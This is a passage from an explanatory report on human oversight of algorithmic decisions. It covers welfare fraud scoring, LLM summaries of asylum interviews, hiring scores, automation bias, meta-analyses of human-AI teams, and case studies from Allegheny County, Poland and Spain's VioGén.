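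The sources disagree on how well the pilot could detect applications that the model should have flagged. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The difference may be partly explained by the Algorithm Register, which shows that ordinary benefits staff still handled unflagged applications and could send one to the investigators if something seemed wrong. This gave the city some chance of finding applications the model had missed, but it was a weaker check than a second screening of every application or of a random sample. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that Smart Check did no better than caseworkers is based on a comparison with earlier periods.

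After the pilot stopped, the city went back to screening by caseworkers, which was also biased. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office also tried out Asylum Case Summarisation, which uses a large language model to condense asylum interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024, staff in two decision-making units logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes less on average with a summary, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. This is a substantial saving, but only a rough estimate, since staff reported their own times and the Home Office picked the units because they were available.

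Technical specialists checked every summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions from each group and found no effect on quality. This is reassuring about summaries that have passed a specialist's check, but it doesn't show how caseworkers cope with faulty ones, because the specialists had removed those they recognised as faulty. At the same rate, an office that summarised 10,000 interviews without this check would give its caseworkers about 900 faulty summaries.

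The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said that this reduced the time saved, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. References would let a caseworker quickly check any statement in a summary, but they would not reveal omissions. If a summary of the benefits claim mentioned the two incomes but not the employer's letter, the caseworker would have no statement about the letter to check.

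The main safeguard is that caseworkers read the original. According to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026), they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, the summary can save time by speeding up the first reading or replacing a second one. Users described it as a refresher, which fits this explanation. But someone who read the summary closely and skimmed the transcript would also log a shorter time, and the pilot's logs don't distinguish between these cases. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decision, though people may not notice what a summary has led them to overlook.

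The tool went into operation in April 2026. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office has since checked, or 22%, failed. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, also found a higher error rate than the pilot's 9%, and adds that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The comparison with the pilot is uncertain because the Home Office has not published its marking form and may now be using a different standard. The larger change is that specialists used to check every summary before use, and now nearly all summaries reach caseworkers unchecked. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the department maintains that the tools only assist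 trained caseworkers and has promised updated evaluations.

Claimants could catch some of these errors, since they know what they said. They may correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth points out that they never see the summary.

There is also some dispute over whether summarising only organises evidence. In an opinion reported by the immigration-law site EIN, barristers stress that the Home Office's tools write new text for the decision-maker, whereas an index would leave the source as it was. Similarly, Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges may use Microsoft's Copilot to produce timelines, summaries of evidence and lists of disputed issues, but not for analysis. A timeline might pass as organisation, but a list of disputed issues is harder to describe that way, because writing one requires working out where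 the parties disagree and which disagreements matter.

### Scores and rankings in recruitment

A ranking can have the same effect as a filter, although it seems safer because it removes nothing from the pile. Suppose the benefits office ranks all 10,000 claims by risk and its ten caseworkers start at the top, spending 72 minutes on each claim. By the end of the month, they have reached number 1,000. If the office then pays the rest, the result is the same as with the filter, except that nobody chose the cut-off. If two of the caseworkers are ill that month, the cut-off moves up to number 800.

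Hiring software fits this pattern. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them. Many used software to score applications, tests or interview answers early in the process. Most described this as support for a human decision, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates.

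In practice, managers were often unlikely to look at candidates with low scores, as ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, explains. It describes a manager with a dashboard that marks each candidate red, amber or green and also gives access to their answers. Her training has taught her to review all of the scores. She starts with the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Everything she needs to disagree with a red score is on the system, but she has little reason to open it. (How people weigh a score that they do consider, and when a score counts as a decision in law, are separate questions for later sections.)

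She probably works this way because there are too many applications to read. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 800 hours. The ICO accepts in its announcement of the report, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), that automation can help employers deal with such volumes consistently and quickly. But its example of meaningful human involvement is a recruiter who goes through every candidate's scores and answers, with access to their CVs, before deciding. Doing this for all 10,000 applicants would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

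Simple filters are easier to defend. Some employers start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically reject those who give the wrong answer. An applicant may misread the question, but anyone can see the rule and argue about whether it belongs there. It is much harder for a rejected candidate to argue with a low score for "adaptability".

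The ICO did not study what happened to candidates, so its findings do not show how many good ones the managers missed, and the employers probably don't know either. They told the ICO that candidates did better in the final stages and that new staff stayed longer, and they attributed the better retention to the initial filtering. But they could observe only the people who got through. To find out whether the low scorers would have done as well, an employer would have to interview a random sample of them without showing the interviewers the scores.

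## What changes when the system proposes options or gives advice?

Advice adds a conclusion to the facts on the caseworker's screen. Suppose that in the claim with the late holiday pay, she has the whole file, including the employer's letter, plus a score of 87 out of 100 and a suggestion to refuse. The system has not drafted a refusal for her to approve. She is free to pay the claim, and the letter is a good reason to, but her decision depends partly on how the list, the score and the suggestion affect her judgment.

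### How a list and a number influence a choice

When a claims handler can only choose from a list of proposed actions, the list limits how often she can be right. If it contains the right action for 94 of 100 claims and she picks that action 95% of the time, she gets 89% of claims right (0.94 × 0.95). Even if she always picked the right action when it was listed, she would get only 94% right. Letting her add an action removes this limit in theory, but she has to think of the missing action herself, and she has little reason to look for one when the three listed options all seem plausible.

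People also judge each option against the others on the list. A request for payslips looks lenient if the alternatives are refusal and referral to the fraud team, but if the alternative is immediate payment, it looks like a delay of several weeks for someone who has already explained the mismatch.

A number works differently, through anchoring, which is the pull of a figure a person has seen on her own later estimate. The size of the pull can be written as a weight:

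*w* = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

Suppose the caseworker would estimate from the file alone that the claim has a 30% chance of being ineligible, and she reads the score as an 87% chance. If her final estimate is 53%, she has moved 23 of the 57 points between the two, so *w* is about 0.4. If she refuses claims above 50%, the score has changed the outcome.

Moving towards advice is sometimes reasonable. A colleague's opinion would deserve some weight if the colleague had checked something she hadn't. But this score comes from the same two incomes she has already compared and leaves out the letter, so she counts the mismatch twice when she moves towards it. A score adds information only if it draws on facts she lacks or combines the facts better than she can.

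### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alarm, without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice despite information that contradicts it. The caseworker would make this error if she refused the claim even though the letter explains the tax figure. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The caseworker would make this error if she paid a claim with a score of 12 even though the form mentions a second job that is missing from the declared earnings.

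In both examples, she had the information that would have corrected the error. If the letter had never reached the office, a wrongful refusal would have been a failure of data collection, not automation bias. According to studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and a user's experience and self-confidence also affect it. Making people answerable for their decisions reduced over-reliance.

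People also reject advice they should take. Algorithm aversion, in the narrow sense, is the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than the person. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* describes an experiment in which people generally didn't use an algorithm, even though they had seen it make better predictions than their own and could have earned more by using it. The researchers suggested that people focused far more on the algorithm's apparently stupid mistakes than on their own more regular ones.

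People who stop using a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake can end up making more errors themselves. Suppose a system that advises on benefits claims is right on 90% of them, and a caseworker is right on 80%. The system reads a typing error as a monthly income of 140,000 euros, and from then on she ignores its suggestions. Over the next 1,000 claims, she makes 100 more errors than she would have made by following every suggestion.

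Researchers have mostly studied the two tendencies in different kinds of task, which may explain some of the apparent conflict between their findings. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that work on automation bias has concentrated on cockpits, medical diagnosis and faults in industrial systems, where somebody could in principle establish the right answer. Work on aversion has concentrated on forecasts, such as how students will perform, where any method will often be wrong. A benefits office does both kinds of task when it checks whether a claimant's earnings this month are under the limit, which is a question of fact, and forecasts whether the claimant will report a new job next month.

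An office can't tell from the override rate alone whether caseworkers are accepting wrong suggestions or rejecting right ones. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are right, and each overrides 100, a rate of 10%. The first overrides the 100 wrong suggestions and replaces them with the right action, so she gets every claim right. The second overrides 100 right suggestions and accepts the 100 wrong ones, so she gets only 800 claims right.

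### Does the pair do better than either one alone?

If the office could let the system decide by itself, a caseworker who uses the system's advice should be more accurate than either the caseworker or the system alone. Otherwise, if accuracy is all that matters, the office would do better to leave the decision to whichever of the two is more accurate.

A simple calculation shows why the pair may pass the easier test and fail the harder one. Suppose the caseworker and the system each estimate a claimant's true monthly earnings. The typical error (the standard deviation) is 200 euros for her and 100 for the system, neither leans high or low, and their errors are independent. If she gives the system's estimate a weight of *w*, the variance of the final error is:

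(1 − *w*)² × 200² + *w*² × 100²

With a weight of 0.3, the typical error is 143 euros. This is much better than her own 200, but worse than the system's 100. In fact, any weight above zero improves on her own estimate, while only a weight between 0.6 and 1 also beats the system. If she is the better estimator, the same habit works well:

| Better estimator | Caseworker's error | System's error | Error of the pair at *w* = 0.3 |
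|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 200 euros | 100 euros | 143 euros |
| The caseworker | 100 euros | 200 euros | 92 euros |

So someone who always relies mostly on her own judgment will improve the result when she is more accurate than the system and worsen it when she is less accurate. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that her errors and the system's are independent. If both rely on the same misleading tax record, they will tend to be wrong together, and combining their estimates will help less.

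*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations so that tasks scored differently can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

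When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of answers (*g* = −0.27). In tasks such as writing a text or making an image, they seemed to outperform both (*g* = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

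One experiment in the collection used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. It was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

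The figures are at least consistent with this. If people's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of the two would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, and someone who always knew which to believe would reach that accuracy. People came within 5 points of this limit with the birds but fell 19 points short with the reviews.

These averages cover very different experiments, and the results varied widely. In more than 95% of the systems, though, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, and only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The poor average therefore mainly reflects how people perform with AI advice, and other ways of combining people and machines might do better.

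### What newer AI changes

Most of the systems in that collection were not generative, so the finding may be outdated. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, with 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers.

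More capable AI has therefore not removed the problem, but it doesn't seem to have made it clearly worse, since the two confidence intervals overlap a good deal. If the 2024 pattern holds, though, the harder test should become more difficult to pass as AI improves, because AI will outperform people on more tasks.

Two of the newer findings could help designers. Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained its output, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Both newer findings are associations across experiments that differed in many other ways, and the researchers present them as ideas for controlled tests.

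The 2026 figures need to be read with caution, even though there are many of them. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can mean that some disappointing results were never published. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably used models that were already old by autumn 2026. It also excludes simple predictive models, so the older evidence is still more relevant to a risk score like the one in the benefits office.

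### Professionals who made little use of good advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, short descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with it. The advice was a list of five drugs. It looked like the output of a machine-learning system, but the researchers had written it themselves so that the top drug was a good choice in two thirds of cases and a poor one in the rest. Five experts had rated the drugs for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

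Following the top suggestion every time would have earned an average of 0.667. The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. Behind this lack of change were two opposite effects:

| Advice | Average score | Difference from no advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | |
| Good | 0.384 | +0.027 (not significant) |
| Poor | 0.299 | −0.058 |

Poor advice did about twice as much harm as good advice did good, but it was half as common, so the two effects cancelled out. On these figures, advice would have to be good more than about 68% of the time to help overall. This threshold is rough because the gain from good advice may be due to chance.

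Explanations didn't protect the clinicians from poor advice. When poor advice came with a list of the patient details behind it, the average score dropped to 0.262, the lowest in the experiment. This may be because true facts about a patient make a wrong conclusion look well founded, even if nobody has checked that it follows from them. Poor advice also didn't make the clinicians less confident in their choices, so an office could not rely on its staff to feel unsure when they have been misled.

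The experiment probably made the advice harder to use than it would be in a clinic. The researchers told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, to keep them from forming a view of the system's overall accuracy. A doctor who uses the same tool for a few months might learn when to trust it.

A larger experiment found that professionals hardly followed advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied hiring and lending decisions by 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained models to predict the results. Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two of these people,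 and earned more if a chosen person had solved more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals chose without seeing a model's grades. The others saw grades from either a "generic" model that used gender and nationality or a "fair" one that didn't.

| Task and model | Professionals alone | Professionals with the model | Always following the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, generic | 59.1 sums | 59.9 | 64.8 |
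| Hiring, fair | 59.1 sums | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Lending, generic | 109.1 points repaid | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair | 109.1 points repaid | 107.2 | 114.9 |

Even when a model favored one person as strongly as possible, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The models' advantage may be overstated because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 people. The professionals did no better than chance when choosing alone, which is unsurprising because experience in recruitment is not much help in guessing who can add quickly.

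*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' conference paper on the experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion and not automation bias. This is algorithm aversion only in the broad sense, which covers any rejection of advice that would have helped. The narrow sense applies to people who have seen the model fail, and these professionals got no feedback on who had been right.

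The advice could do harm even though compliance was low. Without advice, professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, professionals chose fewer Italians. The generic model's effect on gender bias is less clear. The conference paper says professionals began to discriminate against women, but the detailed results in the report show less discrimination against men overall and a reversal only among male professionals.

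The team also tested whether accurate advice can help a biased person to discriminate. Suppose a manager will hire a woman only if she would produce at least two more units than a man, and the true figures are 7 for the woman and 6 for the man. A perfect model would show him that she is only one unit ahead, and he would hire the man. Without it, he might misjudge the figures as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, because the professionals' stated preferences had about as much influence with a model as without one. But this was a weak test, since they largely ignored the models.

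### Risk scores in court and in child protection

Advice can also change how much risk a person will accept. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied how people recruited online respond to risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, and whether the response depends on the defendant's race. A NeurIPS talk on their joint work, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, covers experiments on pretrial release and lending. People who saw the scores made more biased decisions and became more averse to risk.

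Unlike anchoring, this effect changes the decision without changing the estimate. In the benefits office, a caseworker might still put the chance that a claim is ineligible at 30% after seeing a high score. But she may now want it below 15% before she pays, perhaps because a payment that proved wrong would look careless with a score of 87 on file. A test of the score's accuracy would not detect this effect, which supports Green and Chen's demand that anyone who uses risk assessments evaluate their effects in practice. Their participants were not judges, however, and their answers did not send anyone to jail.

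De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers choose which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 the workers have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from administrative records. The highest-risk cases are labeled "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

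For some time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the program, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have caused these errors as an experiment. They later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done up to the end of 2017.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the rate for cases that belonged in the mandatory group rose from 58% to 71%. They also resisted many of its errors. Among cases with a middling displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Later home visits suggest they chose well. Among the investigated families in this band, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and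 for 15% of the rest.

Workers adjusted less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. These 57% were not necessarily wrong decisions, because the recalculated score is only another prediction and a family just below the threshold may still need a visit. But the gap of 9 points is much smaller than the gap of nearly 30 points for scores that were too low. The label and the need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this difference, since workers had to make an extra effort to override a high score but not a low one.

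### What helps people to use advice well

The Allegheny workers had information the program lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the correct records when the program had the wrong ones. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, the professionals saw the same six facts about each person that the generic model used. They could improve on its advice only by weighing those facts better, and they did that poorly. An override is more likely to be right when it rests on a fact the system lacks, such as the employer's letter in the benefits claim, than when it rests on a different feeling about the same two incomes.

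Expertise helps if it lets a person judge the case without the system. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the Allegheny staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would catch as many errors. An office that introduces an advisory system may therefore get its best results in the first few years, while it still employs people who remember how to work without one.

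Job titles and knowledge of AI are poorer guides. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, although crowdworkers gained less than other people in the 2026 meta-analysis. Among the clinicians choosing antidepressants, those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning agreed with the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. The more familiar group also made less accurate choices, yet rated the advice as more helpful. In the hiring and lending experiment, people's own reports of how much they had relied on the model were not significantly related to how often they followed it. Asking staff whether they over-rely on a system is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

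The order of work can also make a difference. If the caseworker records her own estimate before she sees the score, the score can't influence how she reads the file. The office can also measure how much she changes her estimate afterwards, and in which cases the change improved it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which people first predict what a defendant will do, and the system then shows its assessment only if it calculates that the assessment is likely to be more accurate than theirs. People who are already predicting well therefore get no advice that could mislead them.

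Forming a view first has drawbacks. The caseworker has to read the whole file every time, so the office loses most of the time that advice might have saved. She may also become attached to her first answer and reject good advice that contradicts it. In Allegheny County this order arose partly by default, because the program could not score a report until somebody had called, and the workers had probably heard the allegation before they saw a score. The benefits office would have to enforce this order, for example by hiding the score until the caseworker has entered her own estimate. If she has entered 30% when the 87 appears, she can look for a fact that would justify a higher figure, and in this claim she won't find one.

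## What is left to decide when a person only approves a recommendation?

Under recommendation approval, the caseworker handling the late-holiday-pay claim has only two buttons, one to send the drafted refusal and one to return the claim for manual handling. The two options are formally equal, but they require very different amounts of work from her.

### Agreeing is quick, disagreeing takes work

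The caseworker can agree with a recommendation in a few seconds, but to disagree she has to open the file, find the employer's letter, remember the rule on arrears and usually write down why she disagreed. If the office allows about seven minutes for each claim and this takes her an extra twenty, one override takes up the time for almost three other claims.

Disagreement is also riskier for her. EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let *p* be the chance, in her own view, that the refusal is wrong. Sending a wrong refusal costs her *A* in trouble at work, and stopping a right one costs her *B*. She is better off overriding only if *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means:

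*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*)

If wrongly approving a refusal and wrongly overriding one are equally bad for the caseworker, she overrides whenever she thinks the refusal is more likely wrong than right. But if the software logs every override and no manager ever looks at approvals, a mistaken override might be nine times as bad for her. She would then override only if she were more than 90% sure that the refusal was wrong. If she were 80% sure, she would still send it, because of these incentives rather than laziness or gullibility.

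A person who only approves recommendations can still contribute, mostly through her knowledge of exceptions. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, point out that analysts write an algorithm's rules in advance for the general case, while the people who handle real cases learn about borderline situations that nobody can fully pass on to the analysts. For example, an experienced caseworker knows that late holiday pay makes honest claimants look dishonest.

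Whether she can use this knowledge depends on how the office has set up her job. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, ask what options such a person has, what data she sees, whether she has enough time, and what liability comes with her decision. In the benefits office, she can stop the refusal but can't pay the claim herself. Unless she opens the file, she sees only a summary that leaves out the employer's letter, and she has a few minutes to decide. If the refusal turns out to be unlawful, the log shows that she approved it.

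### When review reduces errors

It seems obvious that a second look can only help. It can also do damage, because a reviewer may overturn recommendations that were right. Three rates determine the result:

- *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that she overturns.

After review, two kinds of error remain. She has missed some wrong recommendations, which make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and has spoiled some right ones, which make up (1 − *e*)*f*. So:

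final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

A reviewer who corrects half of a system's mistakes and overturns only 2% of its right answers can still increase the number of wrong decisions. If the system is wrong in 2% of 10,000 claims, it makes 200 mistakes, and she corrects 100 of them. But she also overturns 196 of the 9,800 right recommendations, so the office ends up with 296 wrong decisions, and the error rate rises from 2% to 2.96%.

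Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, so *f* has to stay below *ec*/(1 − *e*). For this system, the limit is about 1.02%. The limit gets stricter as the system gets better:

| Wrong recommendations (*e*) | Right recommendations she can overturn before review does harm, if she corrects half of the wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.02% |
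| 0.5% | 0.25% |

A software update can therefore make review harmful where it used to help, even if the reviewer doesn't change. When the system is wrong 5% of the time, the same caseworker lowers the error rate to 4.4%. If the supplier improves the system so that it is wrong only 2% of the time, she raises the error rate to 2.96%. The office's final error rate still falls after the update, so a manager who compares the two years will probably see no problem. In practice the reviewer may also get worse, since EDPS warns that operators become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare.

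When the caseworker approves a recommendation, the outcome is the same as it would have been without her. Only her overrides change outcomes, so review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. To find out, the office can have someone carefully re-examine the 296 overrides instead of all 10,000 claims. In this example, the office would find that two thirds of the overrides were mistakes.

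Some errors are often worse than others, which this calculation ignores. Suppose all the recommendations are refusals. A missed mistake leaves an eligible person without money, and a mistaken override pays someone who doesn't qualify. With the same rates, the caseworker prevents 100 wrongful refusals but causes 196 wrongful payments. If the office considers a wrongful refusal at least twice as harmful as a wrongful payment, her review is worth having even though it increases the number of errors. This is probably the best argument for human review of an accurate system, but it only works if reviewers look mainly at the decisions that can hurt people.

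### Forty-three seconds

If a caseworker has to approve each of the month's 10,000 recommendations and the office has 1,200 hours for the work, she has 7.2 minutes for each. If the office takes over a neighbouring region's work and the number grows to 100,000 with the same hours, she has 43 seconds, including the time to open the file.

Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, and the team can do 3,600 a month and has to approve all other claims unread. In these checks, a caseworker corrects 90% of wrong recommendations and overturns 0.5% of right ones, so she is much better than the reviewer above. The system is wrong 2% of the time, and the team picks the claims to check at random.

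| | 10,000 claims | 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims properly checked | 36% | 3.6% |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 2,000 |
| Corrected | 65 | 65 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 153 | 1,953 |

The caseworkers do the same work with the same skill in both columns and correct the same 65 claims. At the larger volume, though, their work hardly affects the error rate. Approval has become nominal for more than 96,000 claimants, although the office can still say that a person approved every decision.

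Some real approvers have even less time. The EDPS describes content moderators who must judge within seconds whether material that an automated system has flagged is harmful, often while working for subcontractors under poor conditions. The time an approver needs depends on what they have to find out. A few seconds may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a person driving, but the EDPS points out that it takes longer to judge whether the driver is breaking a rule.

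Managers can also discourage careful review even when there is time for it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared income data from the tax office with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

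### Polish job centres

The Polish profiling of jobseekers, mentioned earlier, shows how an office can give people the power to disagree and then discourage them from using it. The software used 24 items of information. About a third of jobseekers fell into the third profile, which excluded them from the regular support programmes, and they could not appeal.

Counsellors at the job centres almost never changed a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 ministry report that put the share at 0.58%. Counsellors could accept a profile without giving a reason, but to change one they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes.

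The counsellors were also short of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. According to ministry statistics from December of that year, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took no more than four. That leaves about 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. In one understaffed office, the staff handled 60 to 70 people a day.

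AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a similar override rate, just under 1 in 100, and attributes it mostly to lack of time and fear of repercussions if a supervisor later questioned the decision. Habit and trust in computers may have contributed, but the counsellors' working conditions explain much of the low rate on their own. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, also argues that research has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all influence how staff oversee such a tool.

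The ministry also reported that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half never had. If every counsellor had profiled 234 people and changed 0.58% of profiles at random, about three quarters of them would have made at least one change. This rough comparison suggests that overrides were concentrated among some of the staff.

The ministry promoted the tool as an objective replacement for frontline staff's subjective assessments, yet left the final say to the same staff. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that by early 2018 the government had acknowledged some problems and planned changes. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change. The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court had ruled against it. The court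 objected that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the tool could use, so the ruling did not settle whether counsellors really reviewed the tool's results.

### Spanish police and VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to people who report violence by a partner. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police in Madrid in 2022 after her husband beat her. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker had used a weapon. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband later killed her.

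One death cannot show whether the score was badly calculated, because some people at low risk will be attacked even if the system estimates risk well. It also cannot show whether officers usually notice wrong scores. On that question, people usually cite the figure that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* presents it as a finding of an external audit and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm, since the protection a victim receives depends on the score. EDPS also attributes the figure to an external audit, but AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces it to a 2014 study. The audit began in 2021, so it may be repeating a measurement that was already several years old, and the three mentions should not count as independent confirmations.

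The officials in charge have said little about how officers review the scores. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch in a written statement that the algorithm is simple and gives more weight to questions that research has linked to repeated violence, but he declined to disclose the formula. Eticas says it offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times from 2018, and that the ministry welcomed the idea but did not act. Eticas and a partner foundation then reconstructed the system from outside. According to their audit, only 35% of women knew their risk score, so most could not have told an officer that it looked too low.

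### How to read an override rate

The low override rates in Poland and Spain suggest that review is a formality, but they don't prove it on their own. If a system is wrong 0.58% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 0.58% of cases.

That explanation is hard to believe for Poland, where four out of five job centres wanted the system changed, yet counsellors overrode fewer than one profile in 100. They evidently had objections they did not express through overrides. The question is more open for VioGén. Officers departed from the score in 5% of cases, nearly nine times the Polish rate, but it is impossible to tell whether that was too few without knowing how often the score was wrong.

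An override rate also misses the influence people have before the system produces its result. Polish counsellors had to fit what jobseekers said into fixed answers, and the list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness. Some counsellors recorded the closest answer, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions", while others asked further questions until they reached an obstacle on the list. One strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. HIIG adds that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker hoped for, some treated the computer as the decision-maker, and some used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. A counsellor who chooses the answers with a profile in mind will rarely need to override the result. The counsellor has influenced the result without reviewing it, and nobody can check that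 influence afterwards because the record shows only the answers.

Requiring more overrides in response would be a serious mistake. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, observes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the person agrees with the algorithm too often. (A later section covers what the law counts as a real human contribution.) Suppose the benefits office requires caseworkers to override 10% of recommendations, and its system is wrong in 2% of cases. Among 10,000 claims, caseworkers must override 1,000 recommendations, of which at most 200 can be wrong. At least 800 overrides are therefore mistakes, and the error rate rises from 2% to at least 8%.

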